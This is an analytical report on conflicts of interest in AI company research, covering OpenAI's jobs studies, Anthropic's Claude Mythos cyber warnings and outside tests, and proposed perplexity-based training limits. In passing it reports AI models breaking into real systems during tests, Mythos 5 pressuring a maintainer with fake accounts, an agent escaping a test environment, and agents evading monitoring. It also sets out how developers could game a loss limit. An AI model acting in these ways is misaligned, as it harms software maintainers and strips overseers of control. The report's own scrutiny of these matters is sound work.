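Embedded evaluators can check whether a model deceives its users, but not whether it will put people out of work. Developers hold records of how people use their products, which are much of the best evidence about jobs, and they choose which studies of those records to publish. Critics accuse OpenAI of downplaying the harm to jobs. Anthropic faces the opposite complaint, that it exaggerates the dangers of its own models because alarm is good for business.

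### The complaint against OpenAI

In December 2025, Wired reported that OpenAI had become more "guarded" about publishing research on AI's economic downsides, such as job losses. Four unnamed people told Wired that at least two members of OpenAI's economic research team had quit over this, according to Landymore's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth*. An unnamed outside economist who had worked with OpenAI alleged that the company increasingly published work that glorified its technology. OpenAI had a financial motive, since it was reportedly planning to sell shares at a valuation of $1 trillion.

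One of the two was Tom Cunningham, an economist who left in September 2025. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025) reports that his farewell message described a tension between doing serious research and serving as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm". Other outlets made the complaint stronger than his own phrase supports. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* said the team was already "pretty much functioning as" an advocacy arm, and Landymore said it had become a propaganda arm.

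Cunningham now works on evaluation methods at METR (METR, *Tom Cunningham*). He has a stake too, because evaluators matter more when people distrust what developers publish. But he gave up his previous job before the story came out, which makes his complaint more credible than an anonymous one.

Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's policy research, had complained earlier, when he left in October 2024. He wrote that so many people now reviewed the company's output that he found it hard to publish on everything he cared about. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI was disbanding his team and moving its economic researchers under a new chief economist, Ronnie (Aaron) Chatterji. It also described an earlier dispute in which Sam Altman reproached a board member for co-writing a safety paper that implicitly criticised the company.

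According to Wired, Chatterji reports to Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, who became known for political damage control. This reporting line put OpenAI's economic research under an executive responsible for the company's public standing, but it doesn't show that he used his authority to stop a study.

After Cunningham left, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, responded by telling staff that the company should "build solutions" as well as publish research on hard subjects. He said that, as the leading company putting AI into the world, OpenAI was "expected to take agency for the outcomes". A spokesperson, Rob Friedlander, told Wired that OpenAI had expanded its economic research since hiring Chatterji, and that the work covered disruption as well as benefits.

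Neither reply rules out what the sources alleged. A team can grow and publish more while avoiding certain findings. Kwon's memo also contains a reason to delay an unwelcome study, since a company that wants to present solutions along with problems may wait until it has solutions.

### What OpenAI has published on jobs since

Four months after the Wired story, OpenAI published a substantial report on which jobs AI might affect first. Richmond (2026), in *The AI jobs transition framework*, sorted 921 American occupations into four groups:

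| OpenAI's label | Share of jobs | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs at high automation risk | 18% | AI can do much of the work with far less human involvement, and demand probably won't grow enough to compensate |
| Jobs that will reorganize | 24% | Workers remain necessary, but employment may fall |
| Jobs that grow with AI | 12% | Lower costs could attract enough extra demand to sustain or increase employment |
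| Jobs with less immediate change | 46% | No clear effect in the short term |

The first two groups contain 42% of the 148 million jobs in the study, or about 62 million. A company determined to hide bad news would not have published that figure. According to the report, people use ChatGPT about three times as much for work in the high-risk group as for work in jobs facing less immediate pressure.

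The report's wording is gentler than its numbers. For example, it uses "Jobs that will reorganize" for a group in which employment may fall. Richmond states that the categories "are not job-loss forecasts", which is fair, because the report doesn't estimate how many people will lose work or when. The web summary, OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026), has a section headed "Early evidence does not show a simple displacement pattern". OpenAI filed that summary under Global Affairs, which is Lehane's area.

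The sorting also depends on judgements by OpenAI's own model. Richmond asked GPT-5.4 whether each occupation needs a human, for example because the law requires a licensed person or because the work is physical. Richmond also used the model to estimate how much more of each occupation's output customers would buy if the price fell by 10%. This responsiveness, called the elasticity of demand, can determine whether AI adds or removes jobs.

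Suppose AI lets workers produce the same output with 10% less labour, and customers get the whole saving as a 10% price cut. If ε is the elasticity, employment changes by a factor of

$$0.9 \times (1 + 0.1\,\varepsilon)$$

Employment falls by 2.8% with an elasticity of 0.8 and rises by 4.4% with an elasticity of 1.6. It stays the same at about 1.1, so a modest error in GPT-5.4's guess of the elasticity could change the projection for an occupation from shrinking to growing.

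The model's estimates show little sign of bias in OpenAI's favor. For teachers, the model estimated an elasticity between 0.3 and 0.45, while a published study of Wisconsin teachers found 0.72. The model's lower figure makes job losses look more likely. But one comparison can't validate 921 estimates, which Richmond calls rough indicators.

OpenAI's later work has been more upbeat, at least in presentation. In June, OpenAI's *Mapping Europe’s AI Workforce Opportunity* extended the framework to the European Union. In July, Chin and Richmond (2026), in *Work at the Frontier*, reported that 16.8% of work-related ChatGPT messages concern tasks that historically belonged to another occupation. They suggest that AI may broaden people's roles. The same finding could be bad for some workers, since a marketer who can now write her own code may not need to hire an engineer. A September follow-up, OpenAI's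 *How workers are unlocking new ways of working* (2026), pursued the idea that jobs could broaden. In November, OpenAI published a study with Upwork, a freelance marketplace with its own interest in the answer. *Work at the Frontier* highlights shifting demand, new combinations of skills and larger budgets for AI-related projects.

The data behind such studies may be the most useful release for outsiders. OpenAI's *ChatGPT’s expanding world of work* (2026) announced figures on 165 work activities in nearly 100 countries, which anyone can download and compare with employment statistics. An economist who suspects that OpenAI is avoiding a question can now try to answer it, although usage data alone can't show who lost a job.

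OpenAI has also begun paying outside economists. In June, OpenAI (2026) offered each selected project a $25,000 grant, $7,500 a month for a research assistant and access to approved usage data. A year-long project would receive $115,000. The suggested questions include which occupations AI is displacing and who isn't benefiting from it. Researchers design and analyze their studies independently, but must coordinate publication through an "agreed OpenAI review path" to ensure accuracy, privacy, legal compliance and "appropriate context".

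The last of those conditions is the loosest. The preliminary terms OpenAI published set no deadline for the review and give researchers no right to publish over its objection. Apollo Research got better protection for its safety work, since OpenAI may not ask it to redact a finding merely for being unfavourable. The economists' contracts should contain the same promise.

### A withheld study looks like a study nobody did

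The public record isn't enough to establish what happened before December 2025. One research team might complete ten studies in a year, five with welcome results and five with unwelcome ones, and publish all the welcome ones and one of the others. A second team might start only six studies, get five welcome results and one unwelcome one, and publish everything. Outsiders would see the same mix of six papers from each team. Only the first team would have hidden anything, although the second may have chosen safe questions.

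This is the situation in Dye's model, where outsiders can't tell a party withholding bad news from one that has no news. The remedy is to record each study when it starts, before anyone knows the results, with its question, data and planned analysis. The record would later show whether the team published, abandoned or withheld the study, who decided and why. Drafts and reviewers' comments would show whether an awkward finding had been cut from a published study.

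OpenAI already requires part of this record from the economists it funds. They must set milestones that include a "design lock", the point at which they fix their method, and share intermediate findings with OpenAI. OpenAI could easily publish the locked designs, which would let outsiders know which results to expect. It has at least named the people behind the first 14 projects, so readers can ask about any project that never produces a paper, but no such list exists for its own economists.

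OpenAI probably became more selective about economic research, since two people who left wrote about similar pressures and Kwon's memo is consistent with their accounts. But nobody has publicly identified a study that OpenAI withheld or a finding that it changed. The April report is also evidence against OpenAI having a general ban on bad news, though OpenAI published it after Wired had drawn attention to the issue.

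### Anthropic's mixed messages on jobs

Anthropic has warned much more publicly about job losses. In May 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. In *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*, Lichtenberg (2026) describes how Amodei sounded calmer in May 2026, when he said workers might expand the tenth of a job that AI couldn't do, and then more alarmed again in June.

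In July Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, wrote that he saw no significant effect of AI on the American labour market. Unemployment was 4.2% in June. It had not risen faster among workers whose jobs contain many tasks that people automate with Claude than among others. McCrory did not expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably over the following year.

The headline on Lichtenberg's article goes too far, because Amodei's prediction runs until 2030 and figures from 2026 can make it less likely but can't refute it. Still, McCrory's essay is hard to explain if Anthropic wanted the public to hear only frightening things about jobs. But a reassuring finding also has commercial uses, especially when legislators are considering what to do about unemployment.

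If AI had little effect on unemployment by mid-2026, as McCrory's result suggests, OpenAI's economists are unlikely to have found a large effect in 2025. They could still have found harm to narrower groups, such as people starting their careers, or produced worrying projections.

Anthropic has published such projections. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a September working paper from the Anthropic Institute that McCrory co-wrote, sets out three possible paths to 2030. In the modest one, AI raises unemployment by a tenth of a percentage point. In the extreme one, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work, the economy grows by 15% a year and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. A newspaper could quote either unemployment figure accurately, and readers would get opposite impressions depending on which it chose.

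### GPT-2 and the first "too dangerous" model

People have suspected AI companies of using warnings as advertising since at least 2019. That February, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue a text in fluent English. It released a small version but withheld the largest one, saying people might use it to produce fake news, spam or abusive messages. Some researchers accused the company of stoking fear to get attention. OpenAI released larger versions in stages and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

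OpenAI stood to gain from attention. It set up a for-profit arm a month after the announcement and secured a $1 billion investment from Microsoft in July. But the delay also had a plausible safety purpose. Nobody knew how people would use such a model, and releasing it in stages gave the company a chance to find out.

GPT-2 turned out to be far less dangerous than the coverage implied. That counts against the forecast, but it doesn't show that the forecasters were insincere. The evidence best fits a cautious decision that also brought useful publicity. The episode is relevant to Anthropic because two of its co-founders were at OpenAI at the time, Amodei as one of GPT-2's creators and Jack Clark as policy director.

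### What Anthropic claimed about Claude Mythos

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model, and declined to release it to the public. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) called the model "strikingly capable at computer security tasks".

Anthropic said Mythos had already found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws that attackers could use and that the software's makers do not yet know about. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) later explained in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic had been most worried by the model's exploits, which are programs that take advantage of such flaws. Mythos could turn flaws into the components of an attack and then combine those components into a complete attack.

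Anthropic gave companies and other organisations access to Claude Mythos so that they could repair their software first. *Project Glasswing* lists eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of its models and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. The page also lists Mythos at $25 per million tokens (fragments of text) that the model reads and $125 per million that it writes.

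The warning and the price list therefore appeared together. The $100 million is also worth less than it sounds, because it consists of Anthropic's own product, valued at the price Anthropic sets, and recipients may become paying customers. Two of the partners, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell protection against hackers and could also profit from the alarm.

### Marketing, or a bid for friendly rules?

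David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, had made the best-known accusation six months earlier, in October 2025, when he said Anthropic was running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture is when an industry, or a company within it, gets regulation to serve its own interests. Sacks was arguing that Anthropic frightened people to get rules that would hurt its smaller competitors.

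Sacks also has interests, as a venture capitalist who served an administration that wanted lighter regulation. Developers also pay to influence the rules more directly. OpenAI's president, for example, is a main backer of a political fund that opposes most AI safety regulation.

Amodei answered Sacks that month by pointing out that California's AI safety law, which Anthropic had endorsed, exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million. He added that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense. His reply answers the charge about start-ups well but is weaker on large rivals, because Anthropic already had a published safety policy and could comply more cheaply than a competitor without one.

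The capture theory is less convincing because the California law Anthropic supported neither exempted Anthropic nor set rules that only Anthropic could meet. Sacks also made his charge before Mythos, so it isn't evidence of whether the later warning was true.

The programmer Simon Willison, who has no evident stake in Anthropic's success, thought the company's decision to restrict access to Mythos sounded necessary (*Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, 2026). Others accused Anthropic of exaggeration often enough that Epoch AI investigated whether it had overhyped the model's hacking ability.

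### What outside tests found

The UK government's AI Security Institute tested Mythos separately, first on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos succeeded on 73% of attempts at expert-level challenges. No model had completed any of these before April 2025.

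The second test was closer to a real attack. The institute built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, in which an attacker must complete 32 steps to take full control. It estimated that a human expert would need 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to take over the whole network, succeeding in three of ten attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

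The tests also had clear limits. The simulated network had no active defenders and lacked many common security tools, and Mythos wasn't penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had network access, but couldn't say whether it could break into well-defended ones. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* listed this caveat among its key points, so it reached at least some of the public.

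A month later the institute tested a newer version of Mythos. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that this version completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. With so few attempts, the improvement could be luck. If the two versions were equally good, the newer one would still do at least this much better about 18% of the time. The newer version also completed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts. This is stronger evidence of progress because the first version had never completed it.

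Mythos was ahead of its rivals, but not by much. In November 2025 the institute had estimated that AI's hacking ability was doubling every eight months, or almost tripling each year. By February it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, a nearly sixfold increase each year. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reports that both Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 "substantially exceeded" even that trend. OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 the same month Anthropic announced Mythos, so readers of Anthropic's warning would soon have been wrong to conclude that only Anthropic had such a model.

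Epoch AI checked the claim by collecting scores from about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks. It concluded that Mythos was a major advance in writing exploits, the ability Anthropic said it was most concerned about.

The "thousands" of vulnerabilities are harder for the public to verify. A flaw that a model reports is only a candidate until the software's maintainers confirm it, and they usually keep the details private until they have a fix. So readers couldn't check the total in the April announcement, which was Anthropic's own count. But Anthropic also made the claim to companies that maintain much of the software, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, which had the expertise to test reports about their own products. Anthropic is therefore very unlikely to have invented the claim outright, but this doesn't establish the exact number of flaws or how serious the typical one was.

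Such models later caused trouble outside simulations too. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models had broken into real systems during security tests that were accidentally connected to the internet. In one, a successor called Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In a separate British government test in July, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The testers in that case had switched off the model's safeguards against hacking, and they reported no harm. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests.

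These incidents support the warning, although they don't show how often Mythos could defeat a competent defender. They also show that the model could misbehave while following legitimate testers' instructions, a problem the April announcement had not emphasised. Anthropic had restricted the model mainly because of what people might do with it.

### A warning can be true and profitable

The evidence suggests that Anthropic's main claim about Mythos's hacking ability was true. A government body and an independent research group both found a large advance, and the incidents are consistent with their results. Whether Anthropic needed to restrict the release is a matter of judgement. If rivals were only months behind, the restriction could give defenders only a few extra months, but even a short head start helps people repairing a browser or an operating system.

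Anthropic also benefited commercially. It introduced its most capable model to some of the largest technology companies, at a premium price, with a story that newspapers were bound to cover. The model's ability to break into networks made it both frightening and valuable. The AI Security Institute allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt on its simulated network. At Anthropic's undiscounted prices, that many tokens cost between $2,500 and $12,500, depending on how many are read and how many are written. Both a bank testing its own security and a criminal would gladly pay that to find a way into the bank's network.

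Restricting the release also cost Anthropic sales to everyone outside the programme. Nobody has published figures showing whether the publicity and new relationships were worth more than those sales. Anthropic's motives therefore remain uncertain, but they matter less once outsiders have tested the model.

Some invented numbers show why. Suppose one reader thinks a developer is four times as likely to issue such a warning if its model is dangerous than if it isn't. If she starts at even odds that the model is dangerous, the warning moves her to 80%. A more cynical reader thinks developers would issue the warning either way, so he stays at 50%. Both then see an independent test result that is ten times as likely if the model is dangerous. The first reader moves to 98% and the cynic to 91%. They still disagree about Anthropic's honesty, but they now roughly agree about the danger.

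OpenAI's jobs research has had no equivalent test. Outsiders with access to a model can discover within weeks that a company has exaggerated the model's abilities. But they can't test a study that the company decides not to publish, and they may not learn it existed unless someone who worked on it speaks up.

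## OpenAI's proposal to limit AI by its perplexity score

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released figures showing how well the company's models since GPT-3.5 predict text. AI companies usually keep such figures private. Pachocki wanted developers to agree on limits based partly on these scores, and to stop at each limit until they could monitor their models better. Anthropic responded within two weeks. Both companies were debating a measure that might later be used to restrict them.

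### What perplexity measures

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers adjust the model so that it gives higher probabilities to the tokens that actually follow.

Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. If a text has *N* tokens and the model gives the correct token at position *i* a probability of *p*ᵢ, then

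$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose that a model has read "I really" and gives "like" a probability of 1/2, then gives "chocolate" a probability of 1/8. For those two tokens,

$$\text{average} = \frac{\ln 2 + \ln 8}{2} = \frac{0.693 + 2.079}{2} = 1.386$$

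$$\text{perplexity} = e^{1.386} = 4$$

A perplexity of 4 means that, on average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better. OpenAI published the log-perplexity, or loss, which is the average before taking the exponential (1.386 in this example).

A model's perplexity score depends on the text used to test it. Computer code is full of closing brackets and repeated names, so it is usually easier to predict than poetry. OpenAI measured its models on its own internal code. Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) point out in *Paloma* that researchers commonly report a single score for text that mixes many kinds of language. Their benchmark covers 546 kinds.

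The score also depends on how a model splits the text. Suppose two models predict a file equally well, each giving it a log-probability of −800. If one splits the file into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,200, their losses per token are 0.80 and 0.67. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, warned that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so an unadjusted comparison would make Anthropic look much closer to any limit. Defenders of the proposal replied that it wasn't a specific rule and that adjusting for token counts was easy. They were right about the adjustment, because dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens gives both models in the example the same score.

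### The loss record

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) published the record on November 22. *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (Cornelißen, 2026) lists a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, under 0.8 for current models and about 0.76 for a newer one. Pachocki argues that tests of particular tasks quickly stop being useful, while a falling loss has signalled new abilities for years. He recalls that soon after OpenAI switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76, solutions to long-open mathematics problems appeared one after another in a single Slack thread.

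He expects more "transformative capabilities" at a loss between 0.68 and 0.7, though he doesn't know what they will be. A loss of 0.69 means a perplexity of about 2, so the next token of OpenAI's code would be, on average, as hard for such a model to predict as a coin toss.

Two days later METR published *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis of how fast the loss was falling. Cotra and Denain worked on it with Tom Cunningham, the economist who had left OpenAI the year before. They found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, 7.1 times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the old rate but less than five months at the new one, which leaves little time to negotiate a limit. METR had a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI, which had announced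 a project with METR six days before releasing the data, but anyone can repeat the calculation from published figures.

The factor of seven is approximate. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as four to ten, depending on how the trend is fitted. Scores also changed unusually little in the earlier period. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same, despite being almost three years apart.

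Mowshowitz also relays a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for the new tokenizer (the software that splits text into tokens) it introduced with GPT-4o. Its vocabulary is about twice as large as the old one's, which usually means fewer tokens and a higher loss per token. Without a correction, the record would understate the early progress and overstate the later acceleration. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the whole shape of the curve might be an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI acknowledges that it used only a small amount of test text.

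Loss falling seven times as fast doesn't mean ability is growing seven times as fast. Neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's capability index shows a matching break in early 2026. In a note on December 5, METR researchers suggested that models also differ in how much they benefit from writing longer answers. Progress of that kind can raise benchmark scores while barely changing the loss.

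The loss also has a floor, because some text is unpredictable however good the model is. As Pachocki concedes, no one knows how low that floor is. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 on OpenAI's code would remove 55% of the avoidable loss if the floor were 0.65, but only 13% if it were 0.30.

### A limit without a number

Pachocki proposed "common limits" based on "perplexity and other measurements". Developers would stop at each limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. His example of a milestone was a successor to today's method of monitoring models by reading their written reasoning.

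Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea on November 30 in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability, and would loosen those limits as safety methods improve and people become more capable. A developer would have to show that its safeguards are adequate before crossing each threshold. They call perplexity OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ".

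Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. Until someone settles those questions, supporting the limit commits OpenAI to very little. The company does say it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a test environment, and that this came "at a real competitive cost". Shared rules would keep OpenAI from bearing that disadvantage alone. This is a sound argument for such rules, which would also serve OpenAI's commercial interest.

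The same day, Dario Amodei published an essay calling for a different kind of "speed limit". Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones.

### Anthropic's figures and objections

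On December 4, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's loss curve and offered to work with OpenAI on shared measures. 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that the curve runs from Claude 1 in 2023 to three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. The November model has a much lower loss and a capability score well above that of Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model.

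Each company measures loss on its own text, so readers can compare the shapes of the two curves but not their heights. According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, though the change is less clear than at OpenAI. This may be partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in earlier years, when OpenAI's hardly moved.

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss "an excellent research tool" but a flawed basis for a limit. His main objection is that it misses reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists his figures for four OpenAI models, with capability measured on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index:

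| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. The same problem arises with Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

This is strong evidence, even though the capability scores come from Anthropic's version of the index. Pachocki had already conceded that training models to reason greatly improves their abilities without lowering perplexity. Although he and Kaplan mostly agree about what perplexity misses, they disagree about how much a limit should rely on it.

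Kaplan also objects that developers can change the score by changing how they train a model or format the test. He warns that a limit on loss would push work toward reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. Apollo Research found that such training can lead models to put their graders ahead of users, which gives his warning some support.

Kaplan answered that a complete system would need to mitigate the drawbacks. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) puts his answer more strongly, summarising it as "the brake would not work". Kaplan wants to track several measures together, including general capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic and METR have already struggled to measure the speed-up precisely.

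### How a developer could stay within the limit

Developers would want a worse score under a perplexity limit, whereas on most benchmarks they are tempted to make their models look better than they are.

The simplest way for a developer to get around the limit, which involves no deception, would be to stop pretraining just short of it and use the computing power for reinforcement learning, better tools and longer reasoning. The model's abilities would keep growing, as they did between GPT-4o and o3, while its official score would stay the same.

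A developer could also worsen a model's score without making the model much less capable. It could leave text that resembles the test out of pretraining and teach the missing skills later. If the rule counted loss per token, the developer could raise the loss by switching to longer tokens. It could also make the model less confident. If a model gives the correct token a probability of 90%, the loss is 0.105. Flattening the probabilities so that the token gets 80% more than doubles the loss, to 0.223. The token is still the model's first choice, and the developer can reverse the change after the test.

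A developer could also exploit the boundary between pre-training and post-training. It could submit an early copy of a model for measurement, then continue much the same training and call it post-training.

Commenting on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman argued that perplexity would be easy to game in this way. Davidmanheim thought it harder to game than most plausible alternatives, but agreed that deliberately worsening the score on a particular text would be trivial. How easily developers could game the measure therefore depends largely on whether they know what the test text looks like.

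Stein-Perlman also objected that a limit on finished models would let companies keep improving their training methods. AI abilities could then jump as soon as the limit rose, or if someone stole the methods and ignored the limit.

Companies' interest in publicity might limit some of this. A low loss impresses investors and job candidates, and a company that reported a high loss to a regulator would find it awkward to advertise a low one elsewhere.

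### Each company's strengths

OpenAI's loss has fallen steeply in 2026, so a loss limit would restrict the company in an area where it has been improving fast. Pachocki also acknowledged that the figures give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". This evidence doesn't fit very well with the idea that each company favours the measure that restricts its rivals more.

Anthropic's recent progress may owe more to reinforcement learning. The blogger nostalgebraist observes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) that the capabilities of OpenAI's models began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's rate of improvement increased by a similar amount only in late 2025, and nostalgebraist suspects that the same training method arrived later there. If so, Anthropic is objecting to a loss limit even though it would not restrict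 a main source of the company's recent gains.

OpenAI may still have had self-interested reasons for its proposal. It was early to reasoning models and could rely on reinforcement learning again if a limit held back its pretraining. A steep loss curve is also good advertising. Anthropic had proposed its own measures in September. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic would gain influence if other developers adopted these measures, and the first two would be harder for outsiders to verify than a loss score.

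One can tell such a story about either company, whichever side it takes, so a company's motives are a poor guide to whether its argument is right. Kaplan's table is better evidence, and OpenAI can check its own losses in the table.

### What an outside body would need

A body enforcing the limit would need its own test text, because OpenAI is unlikely to hand its internal code to Anthropic. The text would have to be new, secret and varied, so that developers couldn't train on it or easily avoid training on similar text. The body would have to replace the text regularly and score models per character.

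It would also need the probabilities that each model assigns before reinforcement learning, so it would probably have to run the test inside the company. To catch flattened probabilities, it could adjust the model's confidence to whatever level gives the lowest loss before recording the score. It would need a list of all large training runs, with saved copies of the models, to confirm that the developer hadn't submitted a weaker model.

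Even an accurate loss score would not account for a model's later training or its access to other software. In *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, O'Shei (2026) objects that perplexity can't show what an agent will do once it has that access, and proposes testing this directly in isolated environments. The outside body would therefore also have to test finished models and track how much computing power went into reinforcement learning.

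Limiting computing power directly is an alternative, but it has similar problems. *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) proposes restricting the computing power that companies use to make AI more capable. Westover and Sheffield want a definition that still works when companies relabel their research to escape it, even if it also covers some harmless work. A cap on individual training runs would have to be fairly low. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish disclosed on the day of Kaplan's reply that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

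The body would need the right to publish each score and say whether the developer had complied. If the developer could redact the compliance report, as Anthropic redacted METR's study, it could hide how close it was to the limit.

Deciding when to raise the limit may be harder than measuring the loss. Stein-Perlman argues that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume. A developer that judged its own monitoring could decide when its own restriction ended, so the outside body would have to test the monitoring too. METR tested OpenAI's monitoring earlier in 2026 and found several ways for an agent to evade it.

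## Forecasts of AI progress by people with money or influence at stake

Pachocki expects "transformative capabilities" to appear once OpenAI's loss falls to about 0.7. Nobody can score that forecast, because he doesn't say what the capabilities will be. A checkable forecast needs a date and a rule, set in advance, for what evidence will settle the question. It also needs a probability, because a forecaster who says "likely" could mean 55% before the event and claim afterwards to have meant 95%. Forecasters should also keep a public record of their revisions, or they can quote whichever version came true.

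Company leaders, investors and nonprofits all publish forecasts that reach officials, and each group has its own reasons to want them believed.

### Four predictions from company leaders

| Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| Elon Musk, March 2024: AI will probably be smarter than any single human in 2025 | Wrong on any ordinary reading |
| Dario Amodei, March 2025: AI will write 90% of code within three to six months | Right about Anthropic, by his own account, but wrong about the industry |
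| Sam Altman, June 2025: 2026 will likely bring systems that can work out novel insights | Right |
| Anthropic's internal target, October 2025: annualised revenue of $20 billion to $26 billion by the end of 2026 | Far too low |

Altman's forecast was vague about what would fulfil it, but AI has since solved open mathematics problems, which satisfies any reasonable reading. Anthropic's revenue target, which Reuters reported from unnamed sources, was much easier to check. According to 凤凰网's *AI股神”167页投资信引爆硅谷，马斯克亲自下场点评* (2026), the company's annualised revenue reached $81 billion in October 2026, more than three times the top of its target range. Companies have a reason to set targets they can beat, though this one was not meant for the public.

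Amodei's prediction is the most disputed. In October 2025, a month after his deadline, he said it was true within Anthropic and at some companies it worked with. Google, which was not slow to adopt AI, said that autumn that AI generated nearly half of its code. Amodei had also said that AI might write essentially all code within a year, which did not happen across the industry either. Anthropic's own figure for September 2026 was over 90%.

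A Brier score shows how much the missing resolution rule matters. It is the squared difference between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

$$\text{Brier score} = (p - o)^2$$

A lower score is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Amodei gave no probability, but if he was 90% sure, his score depends on what "the code" meant. He scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, which is excellent, if it meant Anthropic's code, but (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81, which is much worse than always saying 50%, if it meant everyone's. Betting markets try to avoid this kind of dispute by writing the rule for deciding the outcome before anyone bets.

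People tend to get better average Brier scores over many forecasts by stating the probabilities they believe, so the score discourages both hype and false modesty. Four predictions picked with hindsight can't establish anyone's average score. Leaders make dozens of predictions and tend to remind people of the accurate ones, which is another form of best-of-N reporting.

The largest claims by interested parties are also the hardest to score. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) noted that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted artificial general intelligence (AGI) within five years. AGI roughly means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. The five-year period ends in 2030, and the companies have not agreed on a test for AGI.

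### Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay and his fund

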